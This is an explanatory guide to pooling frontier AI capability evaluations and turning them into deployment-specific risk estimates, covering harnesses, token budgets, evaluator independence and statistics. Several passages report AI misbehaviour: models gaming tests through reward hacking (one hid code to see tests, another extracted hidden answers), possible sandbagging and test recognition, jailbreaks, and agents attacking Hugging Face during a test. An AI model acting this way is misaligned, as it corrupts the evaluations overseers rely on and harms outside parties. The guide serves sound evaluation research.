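# Combining independent AI capability evaluations and revising risk estimates when deployment changes

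## What capability evaluations measure and what a risk estimate adds

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do under stated conditions, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory experiment. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, run these tests before release. Government institutes, non-profit groups, private firms and academics often test the same models. Their results can disagree because they use different tasks, software and amounts of computing power. Someone then has to work out what the results show together, how much harm the model could do, and whether those conclusions still hold when the developer offers the model in another country, language or product.

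A risk estimate gives the probability and severity of a harm, either in numbers or in ratings such as "low" or "high". Capability is one input to that estimate, but people often mistake it for the whole.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims an evaluation can support into three kinds. The first is about what a system can do when testers push it as hard as they credibly can. The second is about how well its safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits) restrict what users can get from it. The third is about how one system compares with another under equal conditions.

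The right set-up for an evaluation depends on its purpose. To learn what a system can do, testers give it the tools and computing budget that a capable user would have, and they need it not to refuse the tasks. To learn whether safeguards hold, they keep the safeguard configuration in question constant and attack it with the strongest method available to a defined adversary. To compare systems, they use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, and accept that a common set-up may keep one of them from performing at its best.

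A single exercise can test a model's capabilities, test its safeguards and compare it with other models. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, government testing bodies that have since changed their names, published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. Testers using jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round safeguards, obtained answers that the model should have withheld. The model also beat its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the non-expert tasks. It is long out of date, but the findings still show why readers should keep the three kinds of result apart. The 36% score doesn't measure how easily a stranger could get the public version to help, and the lead over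 GPT-4o doesn't show whether either model is safe or dangerous.

Capability results are easiest to misread when testers have lowered a model's safeguards. OpenAI (2026) cautions that some outside cyber evaluations of its models do this deliberately to measure underlying capability, so the results do not describe how the public product ordinarily behaves.

### Elicitation, the harness and the lower bound

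Elicitation means drawing out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) or computing budget. Much of it now happens in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries and instructions during a task. This software hardly mattered when a test consisted of one question and one answer, but an AI agent, which works through many steps and acts on a computer, depends on it. With a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, a model may finish a job that it never completes with a simpler harness. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as the run grows longer.

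A model's measured performance also depends on its budget of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget in a cyber exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget.

Success is therefore stronger evidence about a system's ability than failure. If a system completes a task, it can do that task, provided the testers have ruled out shortcuts and leaked answers. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. Another team then put the same model into a new harness, and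 it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 5% was a valid measurement of the model in the first harness, but it didn't show the limit of the model's ability.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express the asymmetry in a formula. Rank dangerous abilities on a single scale, call the system's true level T, and let the estimate D be the highest level at which any test succeeds. Tests above T fail by assumption, so D can fall short of T and can never exceed it. The size of the shortfall depends on r, the sensitivity of the tests at each level:

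P(D ≤ d) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from d to T.

If r is constant, the chance that the tests fall short by at least g levels is exp(−r × g). The chance of falling short by a full level or more is about 37% when r = 1 and about 14% when r = 2. Nobody knows r precisely, and Bova and colleagues concede that the distribution is hard to quantify. The formula is still useful for showing that insensitive tests err only by underestimating capability.

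Real scores can also be too high, as they will be when testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. UK AISI therefore keeps the two sets of tasks separate, as it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

When the concern is misuse by people, a model's failure in testing can offer some reassurance. Misusers can exploit only the capabilities they manage to elicit, so a failure by testers with better tools is evidence that misusers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, because evaluators may have fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training, which outsiders lack. They doubt that current evaluations give testers enough of an advantage, especially over states. The advantage also disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A failure shows only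 that a particular team, with a particular harness, budget and amount of time, did not get the system to do the task. If scores are still rising as the budget increases, OpenAI wants reports to call the result a lower-bound estimate.

### From capability to risk

UK AISI wrote early on that it could not turn evaluation results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling. Risk modelling means tracing the path from someone's use of a system to a harm, and testing the model leaves much of that path unmeasured. The risk depends on how many people would want to misuse the system, how skilled they are, and whether they have the opportunity, which includes access, money and a way to reach a victim. It also depends on which safeguards stand in the way, who the victims are, how well they can protect themselves, and how bad the damage is if the attempt succeeds.

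An invented case, used again in later sections, shows how much the answers to these questions can change a risk estimate. Several teams have tested Model X, an AI agent, on simulated fraud tasks, such as maintaining a false identity in a long exchange of messages. Suppose a bank gives Model X to its fraud investigators, who use it to write practice scams for staff training. They log in under their own names, the bank records every session, and the agent cannot send anything outside the bank. Now suppose a company puts the same agent, with the same scores, into a free messaging app. Anyone can open an account, the agent can contact strangers, and the filters have had little testing in half of the app's languages.

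The invented Model X has the same capability in the app and at the bank, but the risk clearly differs. The app has far more potential misusers, a direct route to victims and weaker protection. Failed attempts also matter less there. An agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts scores poorly in an evaluation, but a fraudster who can send fifty messages for pennies may accept that success rate. The bank's deployment still carries some risk, because an investigator who turned dishonest might know a good deal about wealthy customers, and a single fraud could be large. Further testing of Model X on the same tasks would not settle how these considerations balance.

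Some evaluations come closer to measuring harm than others. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. Bottleneck assessments test a skill whose absence experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In threat simulations, novices attempt a stand-in for the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' results measures what the model adds to what people could already do, which is more useful for a risk estimate than a raw score. The number of would-be attackers has to be estimated from other sources.

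Developers commonly set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which they require stronger protection. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer first checks whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends partly on the deployment. A developer may also act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. That decision was about protection and gave no probability of an attack.

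### Who evaluates frontier models, and what they get to see

Developers have the most access and do the most testing. They have every version of their own models, including versions without safeguards, and they occasionally test each other's models. For example, OpenAI ran its internal evaluations on two Anthropic models, Anthropic ran its own on OpenAI models, and both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests.

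Outside groups have usually had less access to models, and have had it later. Until recently they often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is itself an evaluator, known for its work on deception by AI systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes exceptions in which outside testers received early versions, biology and cyber testers received models with fewer safeguards, and several groups could see the model's written reasoning. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published.

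Other evaluators examine documents. METR, a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, reviewed one part of an Anthropic risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence it reviewed included five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Outside evaluators gained wider access in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.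 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less access at Anthropic. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with pilots for METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months with scoped access and the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Much of this work concerns what models tend to do when nobody asks them to misbehave, rather than what they can do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read the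 company's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

Government institutes have classified knowledge of threats, which private groups mostly lack. UK AISI has said that good testing requires a version of the model that never refuses, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began with voluntary agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release, as FedScoop reported in 2024. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members work on shared methods. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European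 Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Specialist firms supplement the institutes' work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is arranging to run model evaluations and adversarial tests for Anthropic, for instance.

### Two meanings of independence

People call an evaluator independent when it has no financial or managerial tie to the developer. This independence of interest affects whether an evaluator might bias a result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Independence is less clear-cut in practice. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts model access and tokens from developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose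 who evaluates them.

Statistical independence is a different property. Two evaluations have it when the errors in one are unrelated to the errors in the other, and they can lack it even if the evaluators have no financial conflicts of interest. OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding-agent software, and gives them guidance on elicitation. METR has moved its tests to Inspect, a framework that UK AISI built. These sensible choices make results easier to compare, but they may also create a shared blind spot, a flaw that makes several evaluations wrong in the same way. If a common harness fails to keep track of progress in long tasks, every team that relies on it will underrate the model, and their low scores will seem to confirm each other. OpenAI's playbook does not measure how often this happens, so the size of the problem is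 an open question.

An outside team that reruns the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring can catch mistakes in how they were run, but it inherits any flaw in the tasks. A team that designs its own tasks is more likely to expose such a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum calls these two approaches confirmation and robustness testing. Conversely, a developer's own staff may make errors unrelated to those of an outside laboratory, even though they have an interest in a good result. Someone combining results has to ask about both motive and method, because evaluators can be independent in one respect but not the other. The discussion of thresholds covers the arithmetic of how much a shared error should reduce the weight given to agreement.

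### The order of work

The analyst first establishes which version of the model each team tested, under what conditions, and what counted as success. The next step is to diagnose why the results differ, since an average of results from a strong harness and a weak one describes neither. It makes sense to combine the results and compare them with a capability threshold only after these steps. The risk estimate also accounts for the people, opportunities, safeguards and victims involved in a particular deployment, and the analyst revises it when that deployment changes or when actual use provides new evidence. Recording comes last in the sequence but has to begin on the first day, because an analyst who did not write down which languages and safeguards they assumed cannot tell a year later whether the estimate still applies.

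## Preparing several evaluations so that they can be combined

An analyst combining evaluations first makes a table with one row for each result. The columns are the claim tested, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the harness and tools, the token and time budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the number of tasks and the uncertainty of the score. If a team tested the model with its filters on and then with them off, its results take two rows.

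Four teams have tested the invented Model X on simulated fraud tasks, all with its safeguards off. These are their results:

| Evaluator of Model X (invented) | Tasks completed | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |
| Outside evaluator | 44 of 100 | 44% | 34–54% |
| Government institute | 96 of 150 | 64% | 56–72% |
| University group | 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–39% |

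The intervals come from the standard approximation for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. They account only for chance in which tasks a team picked, so testing the wrong version of the model would not widen them.

### What evaluators report and what they leave out

Most of the inventory should come from the evaluators' reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how testers elicited the model's performance, how well the model did, the baseline for comparing its performance, and how the developer interpreted the result.

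Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit. On elicitation, a report reaches the minimum if it lists the prompting methods, tools and software the testers used. For full credit, it must also state the limits on tokens or time and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Other criteria require the report to give the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. For full credit, a developer must also state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether it chose them before or after the test. The developer can withhold sensitive details if an independent party sees and vouches for them.

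STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can satisfy every criterion if its makers describe it fully. The first version is limited to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend, and an analyst working on fraud could use most of it unchanged.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions about the model's capabilities. Individual evaluations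 met fewer criteria than the three reports combined. The best-documented one in the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

All three reviewers had helped to write the standard, and the developers had published their reports before it existed. Reed and colleagues caution that the findings may not represent current practice, but the findings are still a fair guide to which cells of an inventory will be empty. The analyst should ask the evaluator for the missing details and, if the evaluator doesn't answer, write "unknown" instead of assuming the usual setting.

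### Versions, attempts and scoring rules

A model's name does not identify which version was tested. UK AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a range called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Combining both sets of results under the name "Mythos Preview" would average the performance of two different systems.

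Evaluators also need to specify what "safeguards off" means, because a team may switch off the filters around a model but leave its refusal training in place. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better than the version without them on two chemical and biological evaluations. They suggest that the extra training used to stop a model from refusing may damage its performance.

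It is easy to mistake the number of runs for the number of attempts a model gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times under each set of conditions, but a model could submit up to 999 answers within a single run. In one version of the experiment, it also learned after each submission whether it was right. A score from that set-up is not comparable to one from a test that accepts a single answer.

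Converting between a single-attempt success rate and a best-of-k score with a formula is risky. If every attempt at every task had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a model with a 50% success rate would solve 98% of tasks given six attempts at each. In practice, success rates vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with six independent runs per task. It reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its best-of-six score on those tasks would therefore be about two-thirds rather than 98%. The analyst needs the record of each run to make the conversion.

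Scoring rules can hide differences between models as well as between evaluators. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. Reed and colleagues compared this with SecureBio's later results under its recommended method, which requires a model to select every correct option. Under that method, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling, and an analyst who grouped results by benchmark name would have missed the improvement.

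The number of runs should be listed separately from the number of tasks. UK AISI averaged 15 runs for some models on The Last Ones, another of its cyber ranges, up to 10 million tokens, but only five from there to 100 million. Results at the highest token counts usually matter most for risk, but they can rest on the least data.

### The token budget

OpenAI's playbook reports that UK AISI found a gain of up to 59% from a larger budget, but it omits the underlying scores, so nobody can use the figure to adjust another team's result. The institute's own publications include more usable detail.

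UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in a cyber suite only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took up to 50 million. No model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens on The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The budget also changed the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured in skilled human time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability on cyber tasks, the estimate for the best models rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

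In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by UK AISI and the security firm Irregular, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. The paper's example is a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That gain is a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings, and it could be enough to move a model past a capability threshold.

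The evidence isn't strong enough to use this pattern to predict how a model tested with few tokens would perform with more. The study covered cyber tasks, with too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and according to the study, METR's results suggest the pattern may fail for some software engineering. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The institute still considers it an open question whether runs with small token budgets can predict the results of runs with large ones.

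It is safer to compare results at the same budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If one team let its agent use 50 million tokens and another stopped at 5 million, the analyst can count only the first team's successes within the first 5 million tokens, provided that team logged when each success occurred. Some teams limit turns or hours instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues converted published limits of this kind by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached the same limit. They used the converted figures only as reference points, which seems right, since another agent may use tokens at a different rate.

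The result at 50 million still belongs in the inventory because it indicates what a well-funded misuser could do. The smaller budget is closer to what a casual misuser would use. Matching the budgets makes the results easier to compare, but it leaves out the evidence that may matter most for risk.

The analyst should also record how much of its budget each agent used, because a generous limit does little to show that elicitation was thorough if the agent stops early. In both case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents could check their remaining budget at any time, yet they spent less than half of the money they had for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

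Where success is rare, cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) may be more informative than the success rate. UK AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a model that succeeds once in 50 runs costs about $500 per success, which some criminals could easily afford. METR (2026) proposed a related measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI agents. It measures something different from METR's time horizons and does not replace them.

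### Hazards that distort scores

OpenAI lists five hazards that can move a score away from what the model can really do.

| Hazard | Effect on the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model gets credit through a shortcut | Too high | Search the transcripts for suspicious runs and have people review them |
| Refusals: the model declines tasks it could do | Too low | Count the refusals and report how many tasks they affected |
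| Contamination: tasks or answers were in the training data or are available online | Too high | Use private or new tasks; see whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it |
| Broken problems: wrong answer keys, missing files, unfair scoring | Usually too low, but too high if the answer is exposed | Inspect the tasks, the scoring and the test environment |
| Sandbagging: the model deliberately does badly | Too low | Give the model a reason to fail and read its reasoning |

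OpenAI has an interest in how these evaluators test models, because it develops many of them. Disqualifying dubious successes makes a model look less dangerous, and asking evaluators to run a baseline in Codex puts OpenAI's own software into their tests. Other evaluators' work supports OpenAI's advice on the two points that affect scores most. UK AISI has measured the effect of larger budgets, and METR routinely checks for reward hacking. The analyst should still look as hard for reasons a score is too low as for reasons it is too high.

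Refusals are the easiest hazard to quantify. On a test of 100 tasks, a model might complete 50, fail 40 and refuse 10. Its success rate is 50% if refusals count as failures and 56% if the analyst excludes them. It would be 60% if the model could have done every task it refused. The best remedy is to rerun the 10 refused tasks on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If no such version is available, the analyst can use the range from 50% to 60% when combining the evaluations.

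Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. However, Apollo read the model's reasoning and found at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples from that setting, compared with none in the comparison condition. Because the model may have recognised the test, its correct answers are only partly reassuring. Such recognition could also affect several evaluators' results at once.

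### When a model cheats

Reward hacking has had the largest documented effect on METR's time horizons. To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. METR uses software, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that look like reward hacking, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

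The initial estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, it fell to about six hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. An analyst who used the initial estimate would have put the model's time horizon at about twice the corrected value.

METR (2026) had a harder case in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

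The resulting time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting the runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this strong. Counting them as successes measures the ability to beat the scoring system, which may be useful for assessing hacking skills but isn't what the tasks were meant to measure. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Since May 2026, when METR added an early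 version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, the page has also carried a warning that the current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research work. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's conclusion partly rests on those scores, so someone combining the evidence shouldn't count it as separate confirmation of them. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

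Two evaluators can find different amounts of cheating in the same model. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Scores also depend on how each team checks for cheating. If one team reviews its transcripts and another accepts every pass, the second team's score will tend to be higher. The analyst should apply the same check to all the transcripts or, if a team won't share its transcripts, show how much the result could change.

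### Grouping the results by rules fixed in advance

Once the inventory is complete, the analyst groups results that support the same kind of claim and come from tasks requiring similar skills. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends a separate success rate for each level of difficulty. Suppose two teams both find that a model completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks make up three-quarters of one team's test and one-quarter of the other's, their overall scores will be 65% and 35%, even though their results agree at each level of difficulty.

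Results that don't fit a group may need correcting, re-labelling or excluding. The analyst should write the rules for this before seeing the scores, because nearly every evaluation has some defect that someone who dislikes its result could cite. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for cybersecurity, gives a strict example. Its developers fixed the budget for their agent benchmark before testing, and for other tests they also fixed the prompts, the thresholds and digital fingerprints of the inputs. If an analyst working from published reports already knows the scores, a colleague who doesn't can apply the rules to a copy of the inventory with the score column hidden.

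For the invented Model X, a workable set of rules might be:

- Count a success as a failure if the agent cheated, and show how the total would change under the other treatments.
- Remove a broken or contaminated task from the results of every team that used it, including teams whose agent passed.
- Move a result to the safeguards group if the team left refusal training or filters on.
- Label a result as a lower bound if the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out.
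- Exclude a result if the team cannot establish which version it tested or how it scored the tasks. Keep the row in the inventory, with the reason.
- Never exclude a result because it is much higher or lower than the others.

Under the last rule, the university group's 30% stays in while someone traces the reason for it.

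## Finding out why evaluations disagree

The four scores for the invented Model X range from 30% to 64%. Part of that spread could be due to chance in which tasks each team picked. An analyst checks for this first because it requires only the published scores.

### Testing for chance

A standard error (SE) is the typical size of the error that comes from testing only a sample of tasks. To test the gap between two scores, the analyst divides it by the standard error of the difference:

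z = (score₁ − score₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If two teams' results differ only by chance, z lies between about −2 and 2 in 95% of comparisons. For Model X, the government institute reports 64%, with a standard error of 3.9 points, and the university group reports 30%, with a standard error of 4.6. Their 34-point gap gives a z of 5.6, which is too large to attribute plausibly to chance. The institute's result and the developer's 60% differ by only 0.8 standard errors. Four teams make six pairs, and a large gap is more likely to arise by chance in one of six comparisons than in a single comparison, so a limit of about 2.6 is safer here than 2.

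In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot in which each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for school maths problems (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0):

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
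|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

If ± means one standard error, the 9.4-point gap between the American and British scores on SQuAD is about 19 standard errors (9.4 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 9.4 / 0.5), which is too large to be due to chance. The gap on GSM8K is 1.6 points, or about two standard errors. That is borderline, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one of every 25 comparisons.

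The Network doesn't define ±, but the GSM8K figures are consistent with standard errors. The benchmark's public test set has 1,319 questions, and for a test of that size the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 0.6 points for a score of 94.8% and 0.5 points for 96.4%. If the ± values were half-widths of 95% intervals instead, each gap would be about twice as many standard errors.

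The calculation also ignores that the institutes used the same questions. A hard question tends to lower every institute's score, so some of the chance variation cancels when the scores are compared, and the formula overstates the uncertainty in their difference. When institutes share questions, it is better to count only the questions on which their results differed. If the model answered b questions correctly only in the first institute's evaluation and c only in the second's, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

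In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), South Korea's institute compared AI agents' results on the same tasks in English and Korean. Of 239 cases, the agents passed 50 only in English and nine only in Korean. A paired test gives a z of 5.3 for this difference, while the ordinary formula gives 3.9. The count appears to combine two models, so many tasks probably occur twice and both values are somewhat too high. The paired test is still more sensitive, but it needs results for each task, which is a good reason to ask for them.

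A small z doesn't prove that two evaluations agree. If two teams each use 100 different tasks and score about 50%, the standard error of the difference is seven points, so a real gap of ten points could easily be mistaken for chance. More attempts at each task reduce the noise from a model's own randomness, but they don't make up for having few tasks. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

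### The order of the checks

Once the analyst has ruled out chance, the remaining causes leave different traces in the results.

| Possible cause | What the results look like | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is under about two standard errors and follows no pattern | Run more tasks; use the paired test if the teams share tasks |
| Model version | Scores differ on most kinds of task, even with identical settings | Compare version identifiers, then send the same prompts to both copies |
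| Harness or budget | The gap grows with the length of the task, or one team's runs stop early, loop or hit a limit | Run one team's set-up at the other site, then change one setting at a time |
| Scoring or judge | The transcripts look alike but the verdicts differ | Have each team score the other's transcripts |
| Different skills | Teams agree on each kind of task but not overall | Compare scores by kind of task, or swap tasks |
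| Faulty tasks | Capable models fail the same task on every attempt | Solve the task by hand with the agent's tools |

This order starts with the easiest checks. It also prevents wasted work, since comparing two harnesses is of little use if they ran different versions of the model. Teams should exchange transcripts at the start if they can, because one careful reading may reveal several causes.

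In the pilot, Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. By sharing their code and output logs and reading the transcripts together, the three institutes traced the differences to output parsing, where software picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The British institute seems to have used other worked examples, which might explain why its score stayed lower, but the Network reports no test of this.

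Even two copies of the same model version may behave differently. The Network lists quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) and the choice of cloud host among the details that can change a score.

If the versions match, the most informative experiment is for one team to run the other's complete set-up. Suppose team A scored 60% and team B scored 40%. Team B runs A's harness, with A's prompts, budget, tasks and scoring, on its own computers and its own copy of the model. A score near 60% means the set-up caused the difference, and B can then restore its own settings one by one until the score drops. If B still gets 40%, its copy of the model or its computers differ from A's in some way.

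Changing one thing at a time matters because the effects of two simultaneous changes can't be separated. On SQuAD, the British and Singaporean institutes both used basic instructions without asking for step-by-step reasoning. The only difference the Network lists is that Singapore gave four worked examples and the UK gave none, so the examples are the likely explanation for the 4.2-point gap between them. The American institute asked for reasoning and also wrote detailed instructions, which it spent extra time tuning. Its 9.4-point lead over the UK could come from either choice or both. The institutes varied their prompts on purpose to see how much the results would change, and the design was good enough for that.

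### When the harness makes the difference

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the day of its launch in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Each level is scored by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model takes and squaring the result, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a human gets 1% for that level.

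ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compact the record of a game when it gets long. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

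ARC Prize took the two headline figures from runs with different amounts of reasoning effort, but it published enough results to compare like with like:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, by 36 points at "max" effort and 45 at "high". Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter, where Astra is near the top of the scale even at low effort. Someone who varied effort only in the adapter would conclude that it hardly matters. When the effect of one setting may depend on another, the analyst has to test combinations of settings instead of changing one at a time.

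ARC Prize considers both scores valid, the first for comparing models and the second for showing how well a model does with its own developer's tools. Comparing one model's first score with another's second is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

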